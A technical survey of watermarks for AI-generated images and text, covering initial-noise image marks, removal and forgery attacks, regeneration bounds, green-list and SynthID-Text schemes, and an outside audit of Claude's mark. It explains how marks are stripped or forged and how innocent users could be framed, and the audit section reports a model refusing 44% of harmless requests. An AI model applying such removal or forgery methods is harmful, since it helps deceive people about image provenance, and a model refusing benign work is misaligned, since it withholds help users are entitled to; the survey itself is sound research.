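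Whether a mark survives cropping depends on where its pattern sits. Lee and Cho compared RingID, which spreads a ring pattern over the whole noise block, with HSQR, which concentrates its pattern in the centre. Any crop removes part of a pattern that covers the whole picture. When the crop scale fell from 0.6 to 0.3, RingID's accuracy at identifying the key dropped from 97% to 56%, while HSQR's stayed above 99%.

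### What is "semantic" about a semantic watermark?

Müller and colleagues call these marks semantic because they appear as details of objects and their exact arrangement. Yang and colleagues go further and claim a "profound binding" between their mark and the picture's semantics. But the semantics of a picture usually means what it shows, and the noise has only a limited influence on that.

Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, generated 512 pictures from eight seeds (numbers that fix the initial noise), eight kinds of object and eight backgrounds. Each prompt asked for four objects of one kind. Each seed tended to put the objects in its own characteristic places, regardless of their kind. One seed spread them diagonally across the centre, while another squeezed them into small areas. Ban, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *The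 Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, found small patches of noise that make an object appear at their location. When they copied such a patch into different noise, an object appeared there too, under a range of prompts. The noise thus largely determines where the objects named in the prompt appear. It also affects how many appear, since Li and colleagues found that some seeds produce the requested number more often than others.

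The same marked noise can therefore produce a dog on a beach or a crowded street market, and the detector will find the mark in both. Müller and colleagues exploited this in an attack. They used an unrelated model to estimate the noise behind a single marked picture, then generated a different picture from that noise with a new prompt. The provider's detector often found the provider's mark in the new picture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could frame an innocent user this way. A content-dependent mark would break if the subject changed, because it is bound to what the picture shows.

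The mark depends on the freedom that the prompt leaves open. A prompt for a dog on a beach doesn't specify whether the dog stands on the left or the right, so the provider can let the key influence which side it is on without making the picture worse for the user. Text watermarks use the same kind of freedom when the key influences the choice between "overcast" and "grey".

Once the user has picked one picture out of several, its arrangement becomes part of its value, so an attacker who wants that exact picture has to keep the dog, the horizon and the light where they are. The mark can still be removed, because the detector relies on thousands of estimated noise values, which can change while the scene stays the same. Without the key or the provider's model, Müller and colleagues used an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion to search for a small change to a marked picture's compressed form that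 pushes the estimated noise towards its opposite. After 100 rounds of adjustment, the detector no longer found Gaussian Shading in any of the pictures from four different generators. Tree-Ring took more rounds, but its detection rate eventually fell below 15% for all four.

The attack can noticeably change small faces and lettering, and it lowered PSNR to between 20 and 23 dB for Gaussian Shading, partly because edges shifted slightly. The pictures still kept their subject and composition, so the removed mark cannot have depended on either. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) shows that averaging many pictures marked with Tree-Ring brings out a faint ripple that is the same whatever the pictures show, so at least part of that mark is a surface pattern.

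There is some evidence that features of the picture itself can carry other marks. Lee and Cho tested marks against InfEdit, an editing program that starts from fresh noise but is guided by the original picture. HSQR remained detectable in 100% of the edited pictures and Gaussian Shading in 98%. Since the original noise was gone, the marks must have been carried by features that the editor preserved. Lee and Cho suggest semantic structure, texture or local statistics, but leave open which. Tree-Ring was detected in only 32% of the edited pictures, but it was already hard to detect in these pictures before editing.

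An initial-noise mark is therefore only loosely tied to a picture's value. It survives accidental damage that destroys fainter marks, which helps in labelling pictures that nobody is trying to disguise. Against an attacker, it protects the composition to the extent that the detector can still recover the noise from that composition.

### The weak point is inversion

Recovering the noise works well on clean pictures but can fail after rotation. On clean pictures, Yang and colleagues read more than 99.9% of bits correctly without knowing the prompt or the number of generation steps. When *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) reproduced Tree-Ring, detection of unedited pictures matched the original results, but the AUC after rotation was 0.463 instead of the original 0.935. Changing the model version and the sampling procedure did not remove the discrepancy.

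Inversion also requires the provider's model, or one close to it, so outsiders usually cannot check for a mark. Wen and colleagues regard this as a protection, since attackers cannot test whether their edits have worked. Müller and colleagues weaken that argument with attacks that use a copy of Stable Diffusion to estimate the noise of other generators, including some with a different architecture, well enough to remove the mark.

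Duong, Lei and Lau (2026), in *PGID*, try to repair the picture before the final inversion. They divide all possible compressed pictures into those whose inversion yields a given mark and those whose inversion doesn't. A removal attack pushes a picture just across the boundary. Their method, Progressive Guided Inversion and Denoising, pushes it back in three stages:

1. It inverts the suspicious picture in the ordinary way and stores every intermediate result.
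2. It then runs ten short cycles. Each cycle inverts the picture by a few steps, nudging it away from the stored results, and then denoises it by one step more than it inverted. The cycles grow longer, from one denoising step to ten.
3. It inverts the repaired picture fully and passes the estimated noise to the normal detector.

The extra denoising step matters because the attacker's change behaves like a small amount of added noise, which the model then removes. Duong and colleagues found almost no benefit for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading when they used equal numbers of steps in both directions. With five extra steps, the model began to smooth away the mark itself.

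The table shows detection rates for four marks, each tested on 100 pictures, after 100 rounds of the removal attack. One of them, T2SMark, writes its bits only into noise values far from zero. The false-positive rate was 1% for Tree-Ring and one in a million for the others.

| Mark | Ordinary inversion | With PGID |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 13% | 100% |
| Gaussian Shading | 0% | 100% |
| Pseudorandom code | 0% | 100% |
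| T2SMark | 94% | 100% |

T2SMark's high score without any repair suggests a flaw in the attack. T2SMark's detector adds up absolute values, so a reversed signal counts as much as the original one. The attack on Gaussian Shading reverses the signal. After 100 rounds only 3% of the bits matched, and a rate that far below the 50% expected by chance is as suspicious as one far above it. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (Zhu, Wang and Gao, 2026) uses a two-sided test that looks for both extremes. An attacker could respond by stopping when about 50% of the bits match.

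PGID also exposes forgeries when run with different settings, using up to 15 cycles with three extra denoising steps. This makes most forged marks undetectable but leaves 93% to 100% of genuine ones detectable. On PixArt-α, a generator with a different architecture, 27% of the strongest Gaussian Shading forgeries still passed as genuine.

The provider has to choose between two versions of the repair, one meant for pictures that failed the first test and the other for pictures that passed it. The removal setting takes about 200 model steps per picture instead of 50, and the forgery setting about 300, which is practical for a disputed picture but slow for a platform that screens millions. The settings also need adjusting for each model and mark. The pseudorandom code is the most sensitive, since a nudge that works against a mild attack fails against a strong one and vice versa. Duong and colleagues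 suggest running several versions in parallel. An attacker who knows about the repair could presumably include its cycles in the search for a damaging change, though this would take more computation.

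## Which marks survive when an image is regenerated?

A regeneration attack requires no key, detector or knowledge of how the provider marked the picture. The attacker adds random noise to the picture, usually to its compressed form, and a generative model rebuilds a clean picture from the result. A dog in the picture survives because thousands of numbers together encode where it is and what it looks like, so a little noise in each does little damage. A faint mark is only a slight shift in a secret pattern, so the noise swamps it. The model, which was trained to restore natural pictures, then fills in natural detail instead of the pattern.

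### How much noise a faint mark can withstand

In 2024 Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, turned this intuition into a theorem. It compares a picture x with its marked version x_w and makes two assumptions. The mark must be small, meaning that the distance between the two pictures (the square root of the summed squared differences) is at most Δ. The compression step φ that comes before the noise must also not magnify this difference by more than a factor L:

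‖x_w − x‖ ≤ Δ and ‖φ(x_w) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖x_w − x‖.

If the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number, then any detector with a false-positive rate of ε₁ misses at least the following share of marked pictures:

ε₂ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ).

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof, which borrows from the mathematics of data privacy, considers a hypothetical detector that has both x and x_w and only needs to decide which one the noisy version came from. Only the noisy version's position along the line between them matters for this decision. The two are at most LΔ apart, and the noise along the line has a standard deviation of σ, so the detector's z-score is at most LΔ/σ. Rebuilding the image cannot help the detector, because the model receives only the noisy version, and processing cannot restore information that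 the noise has destroyed.

The table applies the formula to a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked pictures.

| Size of the mark relative to the noise (LΔ/σ) | Most marked pictures any detector can find |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 95% |

Zhao and colleagues checked the bound on 500 photographs marked with a wavelet method that Stable Diffusion uses by default. They used noise 1.16 times the size of the mark, for which the bound is about 7%. The method's own detector did worse than the bound, as expected, since a real detector doesn't have the original picture for comparison.

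The noise needed to hide a mark is far larger in total than the mark. Noise with standard deviation σ on d numbers has a typical length of σ√d. A compressed Stable Diffusion picture has 16,384 numbers, so noise whose standard deviation equals the mark's length is typically 128 times as long as the mark. Removing that much noise with an older denoising filter would leave a blur. Generative models, which created the demand for watermarks, also made them easier to remove because they can rebuild a convincing picture from such noise.

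A further theorem concerns the quality of the result. Suppose a model can restore a noisy unmarked picture to within a certain distance of the original, and fails to do so with probability δ. Starting from the marked picture, it reaches the same distance from the unmarked original with a failure probability of at most

e^((LΔ/σ)²) × √δ.

If the mark and the noise are equally large and the model fails once in 10,000 attempts, the formula gives at most 2.7%. The theorem shows that the mark hardly interferes with a model that would have produced a good picture anyway, but it doesn't guarantee that the model would.

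The factor L is the weakest part of the argument. For neural compression it has no useful general bound, because tiny changes designed to confuse a network can have large effects inside it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could use such changes to design a mark that resists regeneration through a network. That mark would still be vulnerable to noise added directly to the pixels, where L is 1. The theorem also does not strictly cover learned compression, in which the amount of noise depends on the picture, although such attacks worked well in practice.

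### From faint marks to structural ones

Zhao and colleagues tested four pixel-level marks on 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures. Regeneration removed 98% of RivaGAN marks, which a neural network adds to finished pictures, with a PSNR above 30 dB relative to the original. For three of the four methods, learned compression and diffusion regeneration each removed more than 99% of the marks. Learned compression had a higher PSNR, but its pictures looked blurrier, which PSNR barely reflects.

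StegaStamp was harder to remove, and only a diffusion model with a substantial amount of noise succeeded. Its marked pictures have a PSNR of 28.5 dB, compared with 40.6 dB for RivaGAN, so it changes the picture about four times as much, and by the theorem an attacker should need about four times as much noise. For pixel-level marks, then, a provider can force attackers to add more noise only by accepting more distortion in every picture it delivers. StegaStamp's pictures are visibly blurred.

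Initial-noise marks avoid this trade-off because they influence which picture the model generates. The marked picture differs from the one that unmarked noise would have produced, so the distance Δ between them is large. LΔ/σ then becomes very large, and the bound no longer rules anything out. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested Tree-Ring separately. After diffusion regeneration, its detector found 100% of marks in pictures generated from photo captions and 99.8% in pictures from prompts written for Stable Diffusion.

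The theorem leaves open whether such a mark will survive. Enough noise destroys both the mark and the picture, so every mark has a breaking point. Marks are best compared by how much of the picture is left when they break. The regeneration in the Tree-Ring test was mild, and later work has used much stronger regeneration.

### Stronger regeneration

Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, propose an initial-noise mark that needs no inversion. They draw one secret noise pattern A, normalise it and mix it into the starting noise η of every picture:

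η′ = √(1 − α) η + √α A.

With α = 0.5, half of the noise's variance comes from the secret pattern. A small neural network reads the mark from the compressed form of the finished picture, without running the generator backwards. Kociszewski and colleagues trained the network on marked and unmarked pictures with ordinary distortions such as rotation and blur, but without regeneration attacks.

They then compared five marks under seven attacks, mostly on 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked pictures. TrustMark and Stable Signature are pixel-level marks, RingID uses rings in the initial noise, and GaussMarker combines rings with the sign method of Gaussian Shading. The table gives the share of marks detected at a 1% false positive rate.

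| Attack | TrustMark | Stable Signature | RingID | GaussMarker | SERUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned compression | 57.6% | 2.7% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Mild regeneration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 98.2% | 89.3% | 99.7% |
| Mild regeneration, four rounds | 0.7% | 0.6% | 84.1% | 65.8% | 99.4% |
| Strong regeneration | 1.1% | 0.4% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 88.5% |
| Strong regeneration, two rounds | 1.0% | 0.8% | 24.9% | 10.4% | 90.8% |
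| Rebuilding from fresh noise | 1.2% | 0.9% | 77.8% | 91.1% | 99.6% |
| Turning the picture into a video | 23.2% | 1.6% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 58.2% |

Even mild regeneration cut the detection rate for the two pixel-level marks to 1%, the detector's false-positive rate. The initial-noise marks survived mild regeneration, but strong regeneration removed most of the RingID and GaussMarker marks. The early finding that Tree-Ring resists regeneration therefore holds for mild attacks but can't be extended to strong ones. SERUM shows that much of this loss came from how the older methods read the mark. It puts its mark in the same place but uses a different pattern and a trained detector, and the mark was still detectable in about nine out of ten images.

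In another attack, the model rebuilds the picture from fresh noise instead of from a noisy copy of the marked picture, and uses the marked picture only as a guide to content and layout. Yet 78% to 99.6% of the initial-noise marks remained, which agrees with the evidence from Lee and Cho's editing tests that features of the picture itself can carry part of the signal.

Kociszewski and colleagues attribute SERUM's robustness mainly to the method itself rather than to the distortions used in training. Their control experiment supports this only for milder attacks. A detector trained without distortions still found 91% of marks after mild regeneration, but after strong regeneration it found only 52%, compared with 88.5% for the full version. They also suggest that older methods are weaker because inversion adds somewhat to the damage caused by distortion. On 1,000 pictures, the average distance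 between the compressed forms of a picture and its distorted copy was 103 before inversion and 117 after.

Two features of SERUM make its results less secure than they look. First, it puts the same pattern in every picture. Averaging many Tree-Ring pictures exposed a fixed ripple, so a similar analysis may expose SERUM's pattern. Second, Kociszewski and colleagues show that other generators learn the mark. After they trained another image model on SERUM-marked pictures, the detector found the mark in 77% of its output, and in 97% of a third model's. They present this as a way to trace training data, but it also lets someone with enough marked pictures build a generator whose output triggers the provider's detector, without having the key.

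Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can fool a neural detector, but none of the seven attacks targeted SERUM's detector specifically, so the tests do not show how well it would detect marks after such changes. Kociszewski and colleagues also set a separate detection threshold for each ordinary distortion. If they did the same for regeneration, the detection rates somewhat overstate what a provider would achieve, because a provider has to choose one threshold before it knows what has happened to a picture.

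### Changing what the picture shows

Regeneration is meant to keep the scene the same. Nakra and Wu (2026), in *Understanding Semantic Perturbations on In-Processing Generative Image Watermarks*, deliberately changed the scene to see whether this removed the mark. They generated pictures from photo captions with Stable Diffusion and marked them with Stable Signature, Tree-Ring or Gaussian Shading. Software then found the largest object in each picture, and an editing model gave it a new texture, replaced it with another object of the same kind, or replaced it with something different, such as a fire hydrant in place of a dog. They also tested restyling the whole picture, for instance as an oil painting. The table shows the share of marks detected at a 0.1% false positive rate.

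| Edit | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring | Gaussian Shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texture on the main object | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| Another object of the same kind | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| A different kind of object | 3% | 98% | 100% |
| Whole picture restyled | 44% | 67% | 99% |

Nakra and Wu's results suggest that the Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading marks are not tied to what the picture shows. If they were, replacing an object should have damaged them most. But replacing a dog with a hydrant did no more damage to Tree-Ring than giving the dog a new texture, and Gaussian Shading kept about 99% of its bits in every test. Nakra and Wu themselves suspect that Tree-Ring's mark has no meaningful link to the scene's content. They still conclude that tying a mark to how the generator handles meaning may make it vulnerable to edits that change the meaning.

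For Tree-Ring, the size of the edit mattered more than its meaning. The evidence for the mark weakened steadily as the repainted area grew, which fits a mark that is spread over the whole picture and partly destroyed by each edit. Gaussian Shading showed no clear dependence on area, and its bit accuracy dropped only from 99.6% to 98.4% when Nakra and Wu switched to an editing model from a different family.

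Stable Signature, by contrast, fell to chance even when the edit covered a small area. Under Nakra and Wu's formula, the edited picture keeps every original pixel outside the mask, so most of the mark should have survived. The editing model probably re-encoded the whole picture, causing the invisible damage that Yao and colleagues measured in their tests of marks on objects. Restyling hurt Stable Signature less than repainting one object did, which also suggests that its failure had little to do with changes in the picture's meaning.

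These results are good for a provider that wants to label whatever its generator produced, but they are a problem for one that worries about being wrongly blamed for an image. A user can replace the central object of a marked picture with something offensive, and the detector will still report the provider's mark with near certainty.

### Aimed changes and a proof against them

Regeneration is inefficient because it spreads noise in every direction, and only a little of it falls where the mark is. Müller and colleagues use a directed change instead. Their method estimates the starting noise of a single marked picture, then adjusts the compressed form of another picture until its estimated noise resembles the first picture's. In their main example, this transfers the mark from a generated picture of a diving cat to a photograph of the moon landing. Their removal attack, which defeated Gaussian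 Shading, uses the same procedure with the opposite goal.

If a mark consists of signs, as in Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom code, an attacker who can pick which values to change needs a much smaller change than white noise does. To flip 20% of the signs, white noise needs a standard deviation of tan(0.2π) ≈ 0.73 times that of the starting noise. The attacker can instead move the 20% of values closest to zero just past it, which takes a root-mean-square change, over all values, of only about 0.065 in the same units, or one eleventh as much.

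The known defence is to multiply the marked noise by a secret rotation. The rotation mixes all the values together, so an attacker no longer knows which changes would flip a sign, but it leaves their bell-curve distribution unchanged, so the generator works as before. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) shows that a single fixed rotation stops being secret once outsiders can query the detector, because they can gradually work it out from the detector's answers to many random changes. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, this took about 268 million queries, which five graphics processors completed in 23 hours. That is a lot of computation, but an attacker has to do it only once.

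Their own scheme adds a second rotation that is new for every picture, so what an attacker learns about it from one picture is useless for the next. The provider draws a random number and encodes it in half of the noise values with a pseudorandom code. The other half holds signs computed from the random number and a secret key, and the second rotation, derived from the same number, scrambles this half. A fixed secret rotation then mixes everything. The detector undoes the fixed rotation, reads the random number, uses it to undo the second rotation and compares the signs with the expected ones.

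Lee and Chang prove that an attacker who submits all queries in advance can do no better than adding white noise √2 times as large as the attacker's own change. The factor arises because queries may reveal which directions belong to which of the two halves, so an attacker can concentrate a change of size ε on one half. White noise needs a total size of √2 × ε to put ε into each half. Within a half, the hidden rotation makes any change equivalent to white noise. In their tests on 100 pictures, the aimed attack succeeded 8% of the time at the largest change they tried, the same rate as white noise.

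The proof compares how clever attackers are but does not guarantee that the mark survives any particular amount of noise. It also measures an attack by how much it changes the starting noise, not by how much it visibly damages the picture, and a change that viewers hardly notice may shift the estimated noise a long way. The removal attack of Müller and colleagues pushes the estimated noise towards its opposite. An attacker can reverse every value without knowing any rotation, and every sign is still reversed after the detector undoes the rotations. This is a very large change by the proof's measure, so the proof does not rule it out. Lee and Chang did not test this attack, and it would probably work unless the detector also looked for reversed signs.

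Lee and Chang's mark survived regeneration at all three strengths they tried, both as a yes-or-no mark and with a 512-bit message. Those strengths were close to the mild attack that Tree-Ring also survived in 2024, so we can't tell from this result how well the scheme would survive the strong regeneration that removed two-thirds of RingID's marks. It may do worse than Gaussian Shading there, because the detector must first decode the random number, and the signal in the pseudorandom code that holds it weakens quickly when many signs are wrong. Lee and Chang also leave open the case of an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the previous answer, and expect that such an attacker could recover the fixed rotation with enough queries.

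### What removal does to the picture

These results show little about how much removing a mark damages a picture unless detection and damage are reported together. *Disentangle and Drop* reports both for several attacks. Its own attack trains a network to split a picture into a greyscale-like structure and a residual that holds colour and fine detail, then discards nearly all of the residual and repairs the result. Each cell in the table gives a detection score, followed by the PSNR of the attacked picture. The score is the share of correct bits for the three marks with messages and the share of pictures detected for Tree-Ring. For the three marks with messages, which are 32, 96 and 48 bits long, the second column gives the share of correct bits that Zhao and colleagues require for detection at 1% false positives.

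| Mark | Needed | Learned compression | Diffusion regeneration | Rebuilding from fresh noise | Discarding the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN (pixels) | 72% | 60%, 31.3 dB | 59%, 24.8 dB | 52%, 21.7 dB | 59%, 30.1 dB |
| StegaStamp (pixels, strong) | 61% | 64%, 30.1 dB | 74%, 23.4 dB | 55%, 20.9 dB | 62%, 29.2 dB |
| Stable Signature (image decoder) | 67% | 75%, 31.5 dB | 50%, 24.8 dB | 49%, 21.6 dB | 65%, 26.3 dB |
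| Tree-Ring (initial noise) | – | 96%, 31.4 dB | 85%, 25.0 dB | 78%, 21.7 dB | 53%, 27.6 dB |

When an attack isn't aimed at a particular mark, removing a mark from an image's structure does more damage than removing one from its pixels. An attacker can erase RivaGAN marks with a barely visible change of 31 dB. The same attack leaves 96% of Tree-Ring marks intact, and more than three-quarters survive even a larger change of 22 dB. Discarding the residual works better, but it still misses about half of the Tree-Ring marks and damages Tree-Ring images more than RivaGAN images.

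The table also shows that an attack can ruin a message without hiding the mark. *Disentangle and Drop* measures an attack's success by how close the bit error rate comes to 50%, the level of guessing. But a detector needs only 59 of 96 bits correct to tell that a mark is present, and StegaStamp still has about 59 correct on average after the residual attack. Roughly half of the attacked StegaStamp images would therefore remain recognisable as marked. The provider could still tell that its own system made them, but not which user did.

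*Disentangle and Drop* does not count strong diffusion as useful removal, because it overwrites details unrelated to the mark. In a scan of attack settings, the most destructive one removed 90% of Tree-Ring marks but left a PSNR of 18 dB. With no diffusion, putting the residual back raised PSNR from 26.1 to 31.2 dB and cut bit errors from 37% to 10%, so the residual held both real detail and most of the mark. With diffusion active, putting it back did not improve PSNR, because the model had already redrawn the picture.

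This stricter definition makes sense if somebody wants that exact picture. A thief who wants to sell an illustration, or a forger whose image has to match a known document, gains little from a version with different brushstrokes or altered lettering. The definition also prevents an attack from scoring well simply because it has destroyed the image.

But PSNR is a poor measure of how much useful content a picture retains. In the same study, rotating a picture produced a PSNR of about 10 dB, far lower than any of the regeneration attacks did, even though rotation leaves the content intact. PSNR compares pixels at the same position, so it drops sharply with small shifts and, as Zhao and colleagues found, fails to reflect blur. Nakra and Wu tried to avoid this problem by having a model describe the picture before and after editing and comparing the two descriptions. Oddly, restyling changed the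 descriptions more than replacing an object with a different kind of object did, for at least two of the three marks.

Provenance marks mainly exist to stop people from passing off generated pictures as real, and someone who does that rarely needs the exact original. A fake photograph of a flooded street is just as deceptive after a model has redrawn every ripple. Strong regeneration therefore counts as removing the mark as long as the result remains convincing, and the fidelity limit in *Disentangle and Drop* excludes some of the attacks that matter most. But if an attacker has to redraw so much that only the general idea is left, it would be simpler to give the same prompt to a generator that doesn't mark its output. Regeneration saves the attacker the work of getting a particular composition right, and composition is the part of a picture that initial-noise marks are best placed to protect.

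### Video and speech

An attacker can also regenerate a picture with a video model. In the last attack tested by Kociszewski and colleagues, a model generated a 19-frame clip from the marked picture, and the detector examined only the final frame. SERUM had the highest detection rate, 58.2%, while RingID and GaussMarker kept about 40%. TrustMark reached 23%, compared with about 1% after every diffusion-based regeneration. A video model presumably copies more of the source picture than a model that starts from a noisy version of it. But movement shifts the frame's contents, which should weaken marks that depend on position. The test used 2,000 pictures and measured whether a still picture's mark carries over into a video. A mark made for video could use every frame, so a detector that combined the frames might do better than one that examines only the last.

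Neural codecs are the speech equivalent of regeneration. A codec is a network that compresses a recording into a short string of codes, from which a second network rebuilds the sound. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues applies to any list of numbers and any mark of limited size, so it also covers inaudible marks in recordings, which have to be small. An attacker who added random noise to a recording before rebuilding it would therefore have the same guarantee as with an image. Codecs usually round to the nearest code instead of adding noise. Zhao and colleagues note that rounding gives similar results in practice, but their proof requires randomness and doesn't cover it. The closest evidence is learned image compression, which works on the same principle and erased RivaGAN marks with little loss of quality. By analogy, faint marks in the sound wave would be expected to fare badly, and marks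 in slower features such as rhythm and intonation to last longer, because a codec has to preserve those features for the speech to sound natural.

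## Can the words that carry the meaning also carry the mark?

A generated picture starts from thousands of random numbers, and the provider can choose them to carry a mark without viewers noticing. A mark in text has to be carried by the words themselves, and most of them can't be changed if the text is to make sense. The strength of a text mark is therefore limited by how freely the model can choose different words.

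### Red and green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green-word scheme on which many later methods build. Before the model writes a token, the software takes four steps:

1. It hashes the previous token, together with a secret key if the provider wants to keep detection private, and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
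2. The generator splits the vocabulary, usually 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share γ of the tokens.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. Logits are the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities.
4. It converts the new logits into probabilities and draws the token.

The probability of a token is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit, so adding δ multiplies a token's weight by e^δ. If the green tokens together had probability P before, they now have

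P′ = P e^δ / (P e^δ + 1 − P).

The detector does not need the model. It rebuilds the two lists at every position and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, then

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

In one example with γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 36 tokens would have 9 green tokens on average, and the marked text has 28. The probability of getting that many by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion.

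Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tested about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, with half of the vocabulary green and δ = 2. At a threshold of z = 4, the detector found 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, and in many of them the model had reproduced memorised human writing almost word for word.

A stricter version of the scheme bans red tokens. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text can turn at most 400 tokens red, because each change also alters the list for the next token. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a z-score of 6.3. But the ban stops the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" is red, so providers would not want to use it. The softer version with δ lets the model write a red word that is much more likely than the alternatives.

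### Free choices and right answers

With δ = 2, the factor e^δ is about 7.4. If two words are equally good and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%, which helps the detector a good deal and makes no difference to the reader. Now suppose the right word has a probability of 99% and a wrong word has 1%. If the wrong word is green, its probability rises to about 7%. The other 93% of the time, the model writes the right word, which is red and counts as evidence against the mark.

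A random split puts the two words in different lists only half the time. When both are green or both are red, δ changes nothing. The table averages over the four ways of colouring the two words, assuming that half of the vocabulary is green and that there are no other candidates.

| | Two equally good words | Right word at 99%, wrong word at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of green words | 69% | 51.7% |
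| Words needed for an average z-score of 4 | 110 | about 14,000 |
| Average chance of the wrong word | – | 2.3%, up from 1% |

A mark that relied on near-certain words would need about 125 times as much text and would more than double the number of errors. Marks therefore end up mostly in word choices that make no difference to the reader.

*SSG* (2026) tries to recover the signal lost when all the likely words fall into the same list. It sorts the tokens by logit before splitting them, so that both lists contain likely words. In the example, always separating two equally good words would raise the average green share from 69% to 88% and cut the required length from 110 words to 28. Where one word is 99% likely, the same method would still require about 3,500 words, and the wrong word would appear 3.5% of the time. A balanced split gets more signal from places where several words fit, but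 it does not create more of those places. Because the split depends on the model's probabilities, a detector presumably has to recompute them, which the original scheme avoids.

### Marking without a bias

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses for its Gemini models. The scheme picks each token through a knockout tournament. It hashes the last four tokens with a secret key to determine several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, it draws 2³ = 8 candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times. It pairs them up, and in each pair the token with the higher score under the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The second function decides the next round and the third decides the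 final, whose winner becomes the next token. The detector recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

One round shows how this differs from the red-green scheme. If two words are equally likely and only one scores 1, that word wins unless both candidates are the other word, so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. If the scores are reversed, it falls to 25%. Across many contexts the two cases balance, and each word still appears half of the time. A wrong word with a probability of 1% rises to 2% when the scores favour it and falls to 0.01% when they don't, but its average stays at 1%. A mark with this property is distortion-free, because the probability of each output is unchanged for anyone without the key. Dathathri and colleagues prove this property for tournaments with two competitors in each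 match, and a live comparison of nearly 20 million Gemini responses found no loss of quality.

A mark that avoids errors still gets little signal from predictable words. With two equally likely words, one round raises the average score of the chosen word from 0.5 to 0.625. When one word has a 99% probability, the average rises only to about 0.505. Dathathri and colleagues usually run 30 rounds to collect more evidence per word, but each round uses up some of the entropy, so later rounds add less. Better models may also be harder to mark, since they note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further.

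### What Claude's watermark attaches to

Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic, the watermark does not make Claude consider words it would otherwise avoid, such as "nubilous" for a cloudy day.

The mark has nothing to act on when only one continuation is right, such as "Mathematica" after "Principia" or, in most texts, "4" after "2 + 2 =". In code, the mark is sparser and sits in arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. Anthropic also warns that six older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes their sampling settings.

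The mark depends on the wording of a text, whoever had the ideas. If Claude translates a person's essay, the translation is fully marked because Claude chose every word. If someone keeps Claude's argument but rewrites every sentence, the mark is lost. Anthropic considers it arguable whether such a text is still AI-generated. That is fair if a person did the rewriting, but if another model did, the text is as AI-generated as before and just lacks Claude's mark.

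404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objects that AI companies treat words as interchangeable. As a complaint about quality, this applies more to schemes that favour certain words than to distortion-free ones, under which Claude writes "grey" as often as it would without the mark. But the objection also bears on how easily the mark can be removed. If a poem depends on exactly which words the poet chose, then even the low-stakes choices are part of its value, and an attacker who replaces them damages the poem, while the same changes do almost no harm to a meeting summary.

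Outsiders have had trouble confirming that the mark is there. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) audited Claude in September 2026 without the key, relying on the way a keyed mark makes the same preceding words favour the same choices every time. The published test asks a model to copy a sentence that ends in a run of digits and then to name one of four fruits. If the favourite fruit changes with the digits in the same way across many sentences, a mark is a likely cause. In ten configurations, this test never found a mark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. Desyatirikov showed on an open model how this could happen. SynthID-Text skips the mark when the same few preceding words have already occurred. If the software also counts the prompt, copying the digits switches the mark off where the test measures it.

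A redesigned test had the model write out a 40-digit number and then choose between plums, limes, dates and kiwis. Fable's preference varied by 57 percentage points with the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. The audit was still inconclusive under its own plan, because Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. An unmarked open model also showed a shift of 59 points. The best evidence came after Anthropic extended the mark to the other two models, when one of them showed a shift of the same size and pattern, with no refusals. Desyatirikov chose fruits that left Fable some freedom, about 1 bit of entropy per sentence, because with some other lists the model settled on a single word for half of the sentences.

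### Facts with more than one plausible answer

Low entropy protects some facts in a text, such as "Principia Mathematica" in Anthropic's examples, but a model can also be unsure of a date or a figure when only one answer is right. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, tested how marking affects accuracy with 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a passage that contained the answer. They tuned each marking method so that its detector found 90% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, then compared the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with and without the mark. The red-green mark lowered accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, and a SynthID-style mark lowered it by 2.7. The red-green mark reduced accuracy more on figures and dates than on other facts.

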